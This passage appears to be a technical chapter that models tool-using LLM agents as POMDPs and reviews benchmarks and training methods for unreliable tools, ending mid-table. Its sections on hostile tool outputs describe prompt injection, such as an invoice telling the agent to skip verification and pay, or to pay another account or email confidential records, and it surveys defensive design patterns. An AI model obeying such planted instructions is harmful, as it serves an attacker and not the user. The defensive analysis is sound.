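An LLM agent is a large language model that receives a task, then repeatedly calls programs (tools) and receives their outputs until it replies. Code around the model runs the calls and adds the outputs to the context, the text that the model takes in before each step. The agent observes the world only through reports, so the natural classical model is a POMDP. It is easy to describe the agent this way, but many robust methods need quantities that nobody can supply for such an agent.

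### The parts of the model

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan et al., 2026) sets out a mapping to organize a benchmark of tool faults, which the next section covers. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) defines the environments of LLM agents in much the same way.

| POMDP | LLM agent | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | The user's intent, the true data, and how each tool works and whether it is up | Whether the invoice is genuine and still unpaid, what the user wants, whether the tools work |
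| Action | A tool call with its arguments, or a reply | Check, pay, escalate |
| Transition | What running the tool changes | A payment leaves the account |
| Observation | User messages, tool descriptions, tool outputs | The request, the invoice, "genuine", an error message |
| History | The context | Everything so far on this invoice |
| Policy | The model plus the surrounding code | The model, its standing instructions, any payment limit |
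| Reward | Whether the task succeeds, less costs and delays | +10, −40 or −1 |

The user's intent is hidden because the agent has only the user's words. Li and colleagues identify the policy with the model's parameters, but the surrounding code also affects what the agent does. It may shorten a long context, cap the number of retries or refuse a payment above €1,000. To predict how the deployed system behaves, a designer should count this code as part of the policy.

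### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay an invoice if it is genuine. The invoice is genuine and unpaid, and the checking tool and payment service both work. The agent's first observation contains the request, the invoice and the tool descriptions. The agent calls the checking tool, which returns "genuine" and leaves the hidden state unchanged. As before, this report is enough to justify paying, so the agent calls the payment service. The service sends the money, but the confirmation is lost and the agent receives a timeout error. The invoice is now paid, but the agent's context shows only a failed payment call.

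In the earlier payment example, the agent could see whether a call had succeeded, so repeating a failed call was harmless. After a timeout, the agent cannot tell, and repeating the call might pay the invoice twice. Let q be the probability that the payment went through despite the timeout, and suppose a duplicate payment costs 40. For a genuine invoice, paying again immediately is worth 10 − 40q if the second call works. Checking the payment's status first, at a cost of 1, is worth 9. The agent should therefore check first whenever q is above 2.5%.

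The agent also can't observe whether the checking tool works, and this affects its decisions across invoices. If there is a 5% chance that an update has broken the tool so that it always returns "genuine", a single "genuine" report still justifies paying. But a working tool flags 31% of invoices, so a long run without a flag suggests that the tool is broken. After ten "genuine" reports in a row, the probability that it is broken is 68%. The belief that the tenth invoice is genuine is then 0.768, just below the 0.78 needed to justify paying. An agent that starts a fresh context for every invoice can't draw this conclusion, because its history lacks the other nine reports.

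### Where the fit is loose

Nobody can list all the hidden states, because they include the contents of every database that the tools draw on. Li and colleagues contrast traditional reinforcement learning simulators, which have predefined states and actions, with the open-ended, language-based environments of LLM agents.

The observation model is missing too. A designer can estimate how often a tool returns "genuine" for a fraud, but not the probability of every email a supplier might write. Most of the earlier uncertainty sets are centred on an estimated distribution, so they can't be constructed without one. One remedy is to have the surrounding code reduce each output to a few values, such as "genuine", "fraudulent" and "no answer". The designer can then measure the error rates in an audit and apply the earlier methods to the reduced outputs. The remedy fails if the model also receives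 the original text.

An LLM agent produces its next action directly from the context, without using Bayes' rule to maintain an explicit belief about the state. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues describe how an agent's implicit picture of the problem drifts from the true state, after which its actions become repetitive or uninformative. A designer can prompt the model for a probability, but the model's later actions may not be consistent with its answer.

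A language model with a limited context is in principle a finite-state controller, because only finitely many texts fit in the context. But with 100,000 possible tokens (words or word fragments) and room for 100,000 of them, the controller could have about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ memory nodes, far too many for Robust Interval Search. So the designer has to run the agent and measure how it behaves.

### When an observation carries instructions

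In an ordinary POMDP, an observation can change the agent's beliefs and therefore which action is best, but the reward function stays the same. With an LLM agent, an observation can also change the goal that the agent pursues. Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, points out that these agents use natural language as data, control logic and communication protocol at once. For example, a user's request and a supplier's invoice reach the model as the same kind of text, so a sentence in the invoice can work as a command.

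An agent with a correct observation model would treat an instruction in a tool output as evidence about its author. The instruction isn't evidence of what the user wants, because the user didn't write it. Suppose an invoice contains the line "skip the check and pay today", which appears in one in 1,000 genuine invoices and one in ten fraudulent ones. The agent's probability that the invoice is genuine then falls from 0.7 to 0.023, so it should escalate instead of paying.

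The obedient agent still has a policy in the formal sense, because any rule that maps contexts to actions is a policy. The mistake is to analyse a simpler policy than the one the agent follows. For example, a designer might compute a robust value for "pay only after a genuine report", but this value doesn't apply if the agent drops the rule whenever an invoice contains an instruction to do so.

### Four kinds of fault

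Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, used logs of real interactions to identify five kinds of tool noise: failed calls, incomplete responses, wrong facts, misleading content and redundant text. These categories describe what the agent receives. To choose a model, the designer also needs to know the cause and how long it lasts:

| Fault | Example | Closest classical model | Assumption that may break |
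|---|---|---|---|
| Random failure | A payment call times out | MDP or POMDP with a known failure rate, or an interval for it | Failures are independent |
| Lasting drift or outage | The checking tool's supplier list stops updating | List of models, or the tool's condition as part of the hidden state | The designer can list the conditions, and the context holds enough history to tell them apart |
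| Plausible but false data | The tool returns "genuine" for a fraud | POMDP with an uncertain observation model | The error rates are measurable, and the agent gives each output the right weight |
| Hostile text | An invoice tells the agent to skip the check | State-adversarial MDP, with the allowed set based on what the attacker can write | Observations affect the agent's beliefs but not its goal |

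MDP methods apply best to LLM agents when tools fail at random. In *ResiliBench*, Ao, Min and colleagues built a benchmark of software workflows with a base success rate of 0.8 for tool calls, and used an MDP to compute the workflow most likely to succeed. Seven language models completed 51.4% of tasks on average with a basic prompt and 62.1% when the prompt included the computed workflow. However, the benchmark was designed to have random failures, which suit an MDP.

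Outages violate the assumption that calls fail independently. With a success rate of 80%, three independent failures in a row happen only 0.8% of the time. If the service is also down 5% of the time, the probability of an outage after three failures in a row is 87%, so the agent should stop retrying.

Plausible but false data may come from an ordinary malfunction. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes an agent that mistook a stored web error page for real content and produced a confident, fabricated analysis. In that system, people reading the output were the first to catch 70% of the silent failures.

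### Which faults agents notice

*Tools Fail* (2024) examined this problem with a calculator that silently returned wrong answers, and found that models tended to trust it too much. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared silent errors with explicit ones in 24 longer, multi-step tasks, set in simulated environments such as file systems and travel booking. Each faulty run contained one fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a wrong value in the right format. The six models were a reasoning and a non-reasoning version from each of the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families.

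In 1,920 runs, agents reported a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool returned an explicit error, but only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs where the call had succeeded. If unrelated complaints were equally common in the runs with wrong values, the agents detected only about 44% of those values. A second model classified the agents' wording, so an agent that noticed a problem without mentioning it was counted as missing it.

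The wrong values had little effect on the final state of the environment. After a run with wrong values, the final state matched that of a separate fault-free run 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%. But Kraishan notes that a wrong value may change what the agent reports to the user without changing the environment. The damage would probably be greater for an invoice agent, because a false "genuine" leads directly to a payment.

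Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally often.

### Scores with noisy tools

*AgentNoiseBench*, which appeared at the ICML 2026 conference, measures how much task success agents lose. Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite user messages or tool outputs, using a prompt tuned to do as much harm as possible to a strong reference model such as o3. The tasks had to remain solvable. They tested 24 models on two sets of interactive tasks and on multi-step search questions, with four runs per task. Noise lowered scores by 20.8% on average. The table shows success rates for some of the models on τ²-bench, which consists of customer-service conversations:

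| Model | Without noise | With tool noise | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, without thinking | 0.71 | 0.48 | 32% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with thinking | 0.73 | 0.57 | 22% |
| Qwen3-Max, with thinking | 0.87 | 0.56 | 36% |
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 25% |

Qwen3-Max did best without noise, but GPT-5.2 did best with it, so a designer shouldn't choose a model on its noise-free score alone. Failed calls did more damage than any other kind of tool noise. This fits Kraishan's result for missing tools, since noticing an error doesn't replace the information or ability the agent has lost. Noise in the middle of a run usually hurt more than noise near the start or end. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because agents are still cautious early on and have few choices left near the end.

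They also conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and that thinking models were less robust in most settings. Their τ²-bench scores don't fit the second claim well, because the Claude, GLM and Qwen models all lost a smaller share of their score to tool noise with thinking switched on.

The noise was tuned to do harm, so the 20.8% is not an estimate of everyday losses. It isn't a worst case for each model either, because the tuning targeted only the reference model. The newest model named in this section's experiments is GPT-5.2, from 2025. The flagship models released in 2026 may well be more robust, given how much less GPT-5.2 lost than GPT-4.1, but none of the experiments gives results for them.

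### One false output or many

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* isolates the effect of a single false output. The experiment started from runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages. It replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with unaltered tools. There were 3,175 such runs, with three models and six kinds of replacement.

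The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs judged. In 54.8% of all judged runs, it did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. GPT-4.1 recovered 94–98% of the time, compared with 71–78% for Llama-3.3-70B. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence, but they usually didn't notice fluently written false evidence.

A correct final answer therefore doesn't show that the agent identified the false output. It may have found better evidence later or known the answer from training. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) show how much knowledge from training can contribute. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o scored 65.8 out of 100 with accurate search results and 52.7 when the tool returned no evidence, measured by word overlap with the right answer. An invoice agent can't have learned in training whether a new invoice is genuine.

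When every search result was misleading, GPT-4o's score fell to 2.8. It used an average of 7.8 of its eight permitted steps, so it mostly kept searching when it would have done far better to rely on what it knew. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with accurate results, 22.3 with none, 4.7 when all were misleading and 39.1 when only the first was. Lasting faults are thus much more dangerous than isolated ones, and a persistently false tool can be worse than no tool, as it was for the invoice agent whose reports an adversary controlled.

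In Qwen2.5-7B's runs, more hedging after the first search was associated with failure rather than recovery. This is one reason not to treat the agent's wording as its belief.

In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the share of false search results given to agents that judged whether claims were true. Excluding cases where the agent abstained, the rate of wrong verdicts rose from 7.9% without an attack to 40.2% when one result in ten was false, but only to 57.9% when five in ten were false. An attacker who controls a small share of what the agent reads can therefore cause most of the harm, so limiting that share is weak protection. False text in the neutral style of a news agency misled agents more often than text in a formal academic style.

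A second attack planted fake papers that cited one another in a loop. GPT-4o entered the loop in 94.6% of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3%. Across both attacks there were more than 11,000 runs with five models, all from 2024. Zhan and colleagues argue that resisting false claims and avoiding such traps are separate abilities, and that strength in one often comes with weakness in the other. Their scores give little support to the second point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best against false claims and also fell into fewer traps than any other model that regularly used the tools. (Llama-3-70B entered fewer, but only because it hardly used them.)

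### How errors grow over chained calls

An agent often uses one tool's output to write the next call, so an early error can affect everything after it. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, give each response a distortion between 0 (faithful) and 1, based on missing or wrong facts and differences in meaning. They add these up over T calls to get a total D. If the influence of each call on later calls fades quickly enough, then with probability at least 1 − η

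D ≤ average D + (1 + C) · √( 2T · ln(1/η) )

where C is larger when errors have a stronger or longer-lasting influence. Random deviations from the average therefore grow only with the square root of the chain's length.

The tests ran Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B on 50 chains of ten calls each. Distortion averaged about 0.5 per call, and every run stayed within the bound. But any ten-call run would have, because total distortion can't exceed 10 and the bound allows 12.7 even with C = 0 and 95% confidence. At the same average distortion, the bound first falls below the maximum possible total at 24 calls if C is 0, or 96 if C is 1.

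Total distortion also can't grow faster than linearly, because each call adds at most 1. It is more useful to know that distortion per call stayed roughly constant instead of rising along the chain. A constant error rate can still ruin a long task. If each call independently has a 5% chance of introducing a serious error, about 40% of ten-call chains contain at least one.

The assumption to check is that influence fades. This is reasonable if the agent regularly returns to a trusted source, as Fan and colleagues recommend, but it fails if the agent records a supplier as verified once and relies on that note for every later invoice.

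## Training and equipping LLM agents for unreliable tools

The robust planning algorithms in earlier sections need transition and observation probabilities that nobody has for an LLM agent. A designer can instead train the language model on tools that fail, or add information about the tools' reliability to its context. Either way, the designer must first choose a measure of success, because different measures can favour different agents.

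### Mean, tail and worst case

Suppose an agent's tools work normally on 80% of tasks, return stale data on 15% and are blocked on 5%. Two policies have these success rates:

| | Working (80%) | Stale (15%) | Blocked (5%) | Mean | Mean over worst 20% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.835 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Policy B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.823 | 0.713 | 0.60 |

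Policy A has the higher mean because it does better when the tools work, which is most of the time. Policy B does better in the worst case and over the worst 20% of conditions. Conditional value at risk is the average over the worst part of a distribution, and the designer chooses how large that part is. Here, averaging over the worst 5% gives the worst case, and averaging over 100% gives the mean. Policy A scores higher than Policy B only if the average covers more than 87.5% of conditions.

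The designer should rank conditions by their success rates instead of ranking individual runs. A single run either succeeds or fails, so the worst 20% of runs are mostly failures under any policy. Policy A fails on 16.5% of runs and policy B on 17.8%, so ranking runs would favour A again.

It also matters whether the bad conditions come all at once. If the blocked 5% is a single 18-day outage each year, policy A completes nothing during that time. For many companies that would be much worse than the same number of failures spread over the year.

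### Random faults or an adversary

Domain randomization trains an agent on many randomly varied versions of its environment. In robotics, the designer might vary friction, masses and sensor noise so that the real robot's conditions are likely to fall within the range seen in training. For LLM agents, the variations are typing errors, confusing tool descriptions and failed calls.

This method maximizes the average return over the training conditions, not the worst-case return. With the mix of faults above, it would select policy A. The designer can change this by making faults more common in training than in deployment. If stale data stays three times as common as blocked tools, policy B has the higher average return once faults affect more than 23% of training tasks. But the result then depends on the designer's choice of mix, and the method gives no guarantee for any single condition.

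Adversarial training replaces the random draw with a second learner, which earns a reward when the agent fails. Pinto and coauthors introduced this approach for simulated robots in 2017, and the ATLA method described earlier applies it to altered observations. If the agent followed policy A, the adversary would learn to block the tools every time. The agent would then have to become more like policy B to earn any reward.

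As with the learned attackers described earlier, the designer has to limit the adversary's power, because an adversary that can block every tool at once gives every policy a worst case of zero.

The fault-training experiments below all use randomized faults. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to an LLM agent, adapting the tasks instead of the faults. One language model looks for recurring mistakes in the agent's failed runs, and another writes new tasks that exercise those weaknesses. The second model first carries out a valid sequence of tool calls and then writes a matching user request, so every task has a known solution. On customer-service tasks for a shop, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 66.4% to 74.9%. The tools never failed in this experiment, but a designer could try the same loop with faults.

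### Which perturbations cost the most

*AgentRobustBench* applies 22 kinds of perturbation to 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks. The previous section covered its mapping from POMDPs to agents. Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models, consisting of OpenAI's o4-mini and others with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The table groups the perturbations by POMDP component and gives the average loss in accuracy across the models.

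| Component | Kinds | What changes | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | Typing errors or new wording in the request; new wording in the descriptions of tools or parameters | 3 |
| Action | 6 | A second tool with the right tool's name but missing or wrong details; extra tools that look similar | 15 |
| Reward | 6 | Notes on cost or speed, with tool names that suggest the wrong choice | 41 |
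| Transition | 6 | The first call returns a timeout, rate limit, authorization error, server error, unreadable data or format error | 29 |

The component names are imprecise, since the "reward" perturbations change what the agent reads about the tools, which would normally count as an observation. These perturbations mainly made models choose tools by name. When asked for the cheapest option, a model might call a tool with "budget" in its name even though the description gives a higher price. Shortening the correct tool's name caused the largest losses.

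Zhou and colleagues tie each perturbation to reports of real software failures or to published research. In one report, two servers offered tools with the same name and the agent software froze. They acknowledge that the match is less direct for four of the 22 kinds of perturbation.

Larger models were more accurate on clean tasks but often lost just as much accuracy to faults. Qwen3-32B lost 38 points to transition faults, compared with 29 for Qwen3-8B. But among the MUA-RL models, which were trained with simulated users, the largest lost slightly less to these faults than the smallest.

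The transition test defines recovery narrowly. After the error message, the agent gets one more turn and earns full credit if it makes the correct call. It therefore earns credit for retrying after an authorization error, although a real service would reject the same credentials again. The test also can't penalize duplicate payments, so an invoice agent that repeats every timed-out payment could score well.

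### Training on perturbed tasks

Zhou and colleagues then tested domain randomization with ToolRL-DR, which builds on ToolRL, a public recipe that trains a 3-billion-parameter model by group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model attempts each task several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. The reward depends on choosing the right tool and arguments.

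ToolRL-DR keeps the training code and changes the data. One version replaces all of roughly 4,000 clean examples with perturbed ones, and another replaces about half. Both use the 16 observation, action and reward perturbations, which can be written into a fixed dataset. Neither includes the transition faults, which appear only after the agent has made a call. The table shows accuracy in percent:

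| 3B model | Clean tasks | Reward perturbations | Failed first call | Loss from failed call (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ToolRL | 60.8 | 16.2 | 37.1 | 23.7 |
| ToolRL, clean examples | 63.8 | 18.8 | 32.3 | 31.5 |
| ToolRL-DR, half perturbed | 65.8 | 29.4 | 42.6 | 23.2 |
| ToolRL-DR, all perturbed | 64.3 | 31.2 | 41.2 | 23.1 |

Training on perturbed examples reduced the accuracy lost to failed calls from 31.5 to 23.1 points, which is the basis for the claim that the recipe closes about 27% of the transition gap without training on transition faults. However, the starting model lost only 23.7 points. ToolRL had made the model more fragile, and the perturbed examples mainly served to prevent that. Accuracy after a failed call still improved by about four points over the starting model.

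Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to more persistent retrying. Out of 1,194 runs with a failed first call, the model trained on clean examples stopped without making another call in 380, compared with 240 for the model trained only on perturbed examples. Wrong second calls rose from 428 to 462. Many of the extra retries therefore succeeded, but some were wrong calls.

Training on a fault helps more than relying on transfer from other faults. When the training data contained only observation and action perturbations, accuracy on reward perturbations rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. A dataset of the same size that also included reward perturbations raised it to 30.3%.

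Imitation learning did much worse than reinforcement learning. A model of the same size trained to imitate clean examples scored 59.8% on clean tasks but only about 2% after a failed tool call.

### Retry, switch or stop

A test with random failures can reward the wrong behaviour. If a fault disappears on the next call, an agent that blindly retries looks robust. If the fault persists, an agent that makes one sensible retry and then runs out of options looks bad. To separate skill from luck, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, assign each training episode to one of three situations:

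- **Retry:** the original tool can still do the job, although individual calls may fail.
- **Switch:** one tool stays blocked for the whole episode, but an equivalent tool remains available.
- **Stop:** every route to a solution is blocked, so the agent should hand the task to a person.

Apart from these blocks, each call has a 60% chance of having no fault. Otherwise it has one of nine faults, of which six produce an error message and three silently return partial, stale or wrong data. An episode contains at most five random faults, with no more than two in a row on the same tool. Chen and colleagues describe this as a severe stress test and don't claim that real services fail so often.

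The evaluation covered seven models on ten groups of tasks from customer service and function calling. Tool faults lowered success rates in 69 of the 70 comparisons, by between 1.8 and 46.7 percentage points. The exception was Qwen3-8B, whose success rate rose by six points on 50 airline tasks, a change within the noise. Good performance with working tools gave little protection against faults. GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5 completed about 90% of telecom tasks without faults, but their success rates fell by 20 to 21 points with them.

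In these simulations, a call that returns an error message has never taken effect, so retrying is always safe. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out calls that fail after doing part of their work. The invoice agent's lost payment confirmation is one such case. An agent trained in their environment could learn to repeat payments, so the surrounding code should require a status check before any retry.

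### A record of tool reliability

The first remedy, which Chen and colleagues call Bayesian Tool Memory, leaves the model unchanged and adds a block of text to its standing instructions. The text lists estimated recovery rates for each tool and type of error, alternative tools, and rules such as retrying at least once and confirming every required field before an irreversible action.

The recovery rates come from Beta distributions, which represent beliefs about unknown probabilities. The two parameters of a Beta distribution work like counts of successes and failures. Suppose the invoice agent's checking tool timed out in ten past episodes, and the agent still completed the task in seven of them. Starting from Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate as equally likely, the updated belief is Beta(8, 4), with a mean of 8/12, or 0.67. If the next three episodes with a timeout all fail, the belief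 becomes Beta(8, 7) and the mean drops to 0.53. The agent compares this mean with the rate for an alternative tool to decide whether to retry or switch.

The instructions show only the means, not how much evidence supports them. If the agent switched to a backup tool in four episodes and completed three, the belief is Beta(4, 2), which also has a mean of 0.67. But the lower 5% limit is 0.34 for the backup, compared with 0.44 for the original tool. This difference matters in practice because Chen and colleagues had only 6 to 20 observations for each switch. A cautious designer could show the lower limits instead of the means.

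The estimate also adapts slowly once the counts are large. After 700 recoveries in 1,000 episodes, 50 failures in a row lower the mean only from 0.70 to 0.67. The method assumes a fixed recovery rate, so if a tool can break, the record needs to give old episodes less weight.

The numbers measure how often whole episodes succeed after an error, so errors from a tool used mainly for easy tasks look more recoverable than they are. The updates also rely on the benchmark's score for each episode, but the invoice agent may have to wait months to learn that it paid a fraudulent invoice.

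The second remedy is to train the model with reinforcement learning on the three situations, with the record in its context to help it discover useful behaviour. The table shows success on 402 shop tasks that were not used for training or for the initial record. The last column shows results with five alternative tools added.

| Qwen3-4B | No faults | Faults | Faults, with extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
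| Unchanged | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| With the record | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained, without the record | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Trained, with the record | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

The record raised success under faults by 16.8 points without any training. Reinforcement learning added another 3.9 points, and the trained model kept a gain of 6.3 points when the record was removed. Lower fault rates leave fewer failures to fix, so the gains are smaller. When 95% of calls were clean, training and the record together raised success from 53.2% to 62.2%.

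Most of the record's benefit comes from its rules and list of alternatives. On a larger set of tasks that included the training tasks, the Bayesian estimates alone raised success from 23.2% to 24.9%, while the rules and alternatives, with no information about past reliability, raised it to 33.7%. Updating the estimates after each episode brought success to 40.8%, close to the 41.6% achieved by starting from historical estimates. A designer without data can therefore start with written rules and alternatives, then collect counts as the agent runs. Chen and colleagues didn't test the rules and the alternatives separately.

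The record also makes the agent more expensive to run. Under faults, the agent's average token use rose from about 70,000 to 110,000 per task, partly because it took more steps to recover.

### Which faults the remedies help with

Success rates by fault type show how the remedies affect the worst condition as well as the mean:

| Fault | Unchanged | With the record | Trained, with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
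| Server error | 6.2% | 31.2% | 34.8% |
| Timeout | 12.4% | 32.5% | 38.1% |
| Authorization error | 13.5% | 25.9% | 36.1% |
| Partial data | 20.6% | 29.1% | 33.6% |
| Stale data | 28.9% | 31.6% | 37.0% |
| Wrong facts | 33.8% | 29.2% | 39.8% |

The lowest success rate across all nine faults rose from 6.2% to 25.9% with the record, and to 33.6% with both the record and training. The training maximized an average, but it also improved the worst result in this test, which used the same faults as training.

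The reliability record helped most when the tool returned an error message. It helped little with stale data and may have made performance slightly worse when the tool returned wrong facts. This is plausible, because advice on what to do after an error is no use to an agent that hasn't noticed one. For the invoice agent, the most expensive fault is a false "genuine" result, which a reliability record would probably do little to prevent.

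### Why correct stopping earned no reward

In training, a completed task earned up to 1 point, with deductions for long runs and repeated calls. An incomplete task earned at most 0.3, depending on how many of the required actions the agent had carried out. In the "stop" episodes, the agent could not complete the task and earned nothing extra for handing it over.

Chen and colleagues left out a reward for stopping because it could teach the agent to give up too early. A rough calculation supports their concern. In the final phase of training, 25% of episodes were impossible. If success and correct stopping each earned 1 point, and the agent couldn't tell which episodes were impossible, always stopping would earn an average of 0.25 points per episode. Always trying, with a 20% success rate on solvable episodes, would earn only 0.15, ignoring partial credit. A reward below 0.6 for correct stopping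 would remove the incentive to always stop, though this limit would change as the agent improved.

As a result, the experiment doesn't show that training taught the agent when to stop. The record includes rules requiring the agent to hand over a task once it has tried the alternatives, and the reported success rates include only settings where the task remained solvable. An invoice agent's designer has an advantage because escalating has a known value of −1. Training could use that value for every escalation, whether or not the tools were working, so the agent would learn to stop when continuing to try was worth less than −1.

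### How much noise to use in training

Noise in training can also impair learning. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 3B model to plan trips under constraints such as a budget while a share of its tool calls failed at random, then tested it with working tools. A failure rate of up to 5% during training did little harm, but at 10% learning became slower and less stable, and final success fell clearly.

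Failures add up over a long task. The example runs the model had copied before this training averaged about nine tool calls, so at a failure rate of 10%, about 61% of such runs would contain at least one failure. Wu and colleagues explain that when few attempts succeed, the model gets too little reward to learn from. Their results on task difficulty fit this explanation, since training only on hard tasks gave a success rate of 25.9%, compared with 49.9% for a mixture of easy, medium and hard ones. They didn't test the models with failing tools, so the experiment shows how much the noise hurt performance but not whether training with it made the agent more robust.

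*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes NoisyAgent, a training method that avoids this problem by mixing clean and noisy attempts at each task. The noise includes vague or inconsistent users, as well as tools that fail or return incomplete, misleading or redundant output. Training starts without noise. Whenever the success rate with noise comes within five percentage points of the rate without it, the noise becomes harder and the share of noisy attempts increases, up to half.

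The method also scores clean and noisy attempts separately. Suppose 80% of clean attempts succeed but only 20% of noisy ones do. If both kinds share one average, a noisy success gets the same credit as a clean one. With separate averages, scaled by the spread in each group, a noisy success gets four times as much credit as a clean one. Training then puts more weight on the rare attempts in which the agent copes with a fault.

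The table shows average success on food-delivery tasks for versions of the method with an 8B model:

| Training | Tested with noise | Tested without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| No noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Mixed, fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Mixed, rising difficulty | 21.50% | 22.25% |

Adding noise to every attempt removed most of the benefit of training, even when the test also contained noise. Mixing clean and noisy attempts mattered much more than raising the difficulty gradually.

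The experiments with heavier noise fit the same pattern. Bench2Robust made faults far more common than the 10% that harmed Wu and colleagues' model, but it kept half of its training attempts clean, increased faults gradually, and gave partial credit for failed tasks. ToolRL-DR perturbed every example without reducing clean accuracy, probably because each example tested a single decision and still had a correct answer. A designer should therefore monitor how often training attempts succeed and reduce the noise if successes become rare.

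In noisy tests across six task areas of *AgentNoiseBench*, NoisyAgent beat the same reinforcement learning without training noise by an average of 3.8 points for the 8B model and 4.7 points for a 32B model. In tests without noise, it was 1.3 and 1.8 points better. The benchmark's types of tool noise largely match those used in training, so these gains may not extend to unfamiliar faults.

On noisy shop tasks, the 8B agent made 11.4 tool calls per task after training with noise, compared with 13.7 after training without it, whereas ToolRL-DR made its model retry more. Fewer retries therefore don't mean that training for robustness has failed.

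### From small models to larger ones

The largest model trained in these experiments had 32 billion parameters, and most had 3 to 8 billion. The results support some predictions about larger models better than others.

Larger models will probably still lose performance when tools fail. Qwen3-235B lost between 6 and 33.5 points in every group of tasks in Bench2Robust. How much training would help larger models is much less certain. With Qwen3-8B, the record and reinforcement learning together raised success under faults from 33.3% to 41.4%, a gain of 8.1 points compared with 20.7 for the 4B model. This might mean that stronger models have less to gain, but the two models differed in more than size, because only the 4B model reasoned at length before answering. NoisyAgent's gains were slightly larger at 32B than at 8B.

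A training recipe may also need to change with model size. Wu and colleagues found that their 1.5B and 3B models learned best when the reward moved in stages from partial credit to full success, while their 7B model did best with partial credit throughout. They leave open which reward works best for larger models.

Skills learned in one area transferred only weakly to others. The 4B model trained on shop tasks gained 2.7 points under faults on airline tasks and 1.5 on function calling, and its change on telecom tasks was within the noise. Giving the untrained model a record written for the new area raised success by 5.9 points on airline tasks and 3.0 on function calling. So if the agent's tools change often, updating the record is likely a better use of effort than retraining.

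Each trained model in Bench2Robust came from a single training run, so another run might give a different gain. A designer who uses a commercial model may be unable to train it, but can still add a record and measure its effect by running the same tasks and faults with and without the record. The test should report success for each type of fault, because average success can rise even when success falls on the fault that does the most harm.

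## Limiting what hostile tool outputs can make an agent do

If an adversary writes every report an agent receives, the agent does best to ignore the reports. The invoice agent would then escalate everything, for a payoff of −1. Most adversaries control only part of what an agent reads, so a designer can try to keep the reliable information and limit the harm from the rest.

### How much control the agent can tolerate

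Suppose the adversary chooses the report for a random share e of invoices, and the tool works normally on the others. Paying on "genuine" earns 3.59 per invoice when the tool works and −12.7 when the adversary picks the report, so on average it is worth

(1 − e) × 3.59 − e × 12.7 = 3.59 − 16.29e

This drops to −1 at e = 4.59/16.29, or about 0.28. Above that share, the agent should escalate everything. The −12.7 figure applies to an adversary who also wants genuine invoices rejected. If fraudsters can alter only the reports on their own invoices, the agent can tolerate false reports on about 49% of frauds.

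A second report helps if it comes from an independent source. Two independent "genuine" reports raise the belief that an invoice is genuine to 0.567/0.579 = 0.979. If the second report merely copies the first, the belief stays at 0.913. The agent should pay in both cases. If fraud were more common, at 60% of invoices, one "genuine" report would give a belief of 0.75, too low to justify paying, while two independent ones would give 0.931. An agent that mistook a copy for an independent report would then pay when it should escalate.

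Independent sources also protect against an attacker who can corrupt only one of them. Suppose a fraudster can make one of two tools return "genuine" for every fraud, and the designer doesn't know which. Following the corrupted tool alone is worth −5.77 per invoice. Paying only when both tools return "genuine" is worth 2.90 whichever tool is corrupted, because the other tool still stops 80% of frauds. This protection disappears if both tools query the same supplier database and the fraudster can edit it. The designer therefore needs to know each report's provenance, meaning who produced it and from what data.

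### Prompt injection and restricted agents

These calculations assume that a false report can only change whether the agent pays or escalates, but text can also make an LLM agent take other actions. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in the data an agent reads so that the agent carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's. A hostile invoice might get the agent to pay a different account or email confidential records, and the loss could then be far more than 40.

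Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model. They propose restricting agents instead, so that untrusted input cannot trigger a consequential action once the agent has read it. Their six patterns do this to different degrees:

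| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through tool outputs, but the agent can't react to results either |
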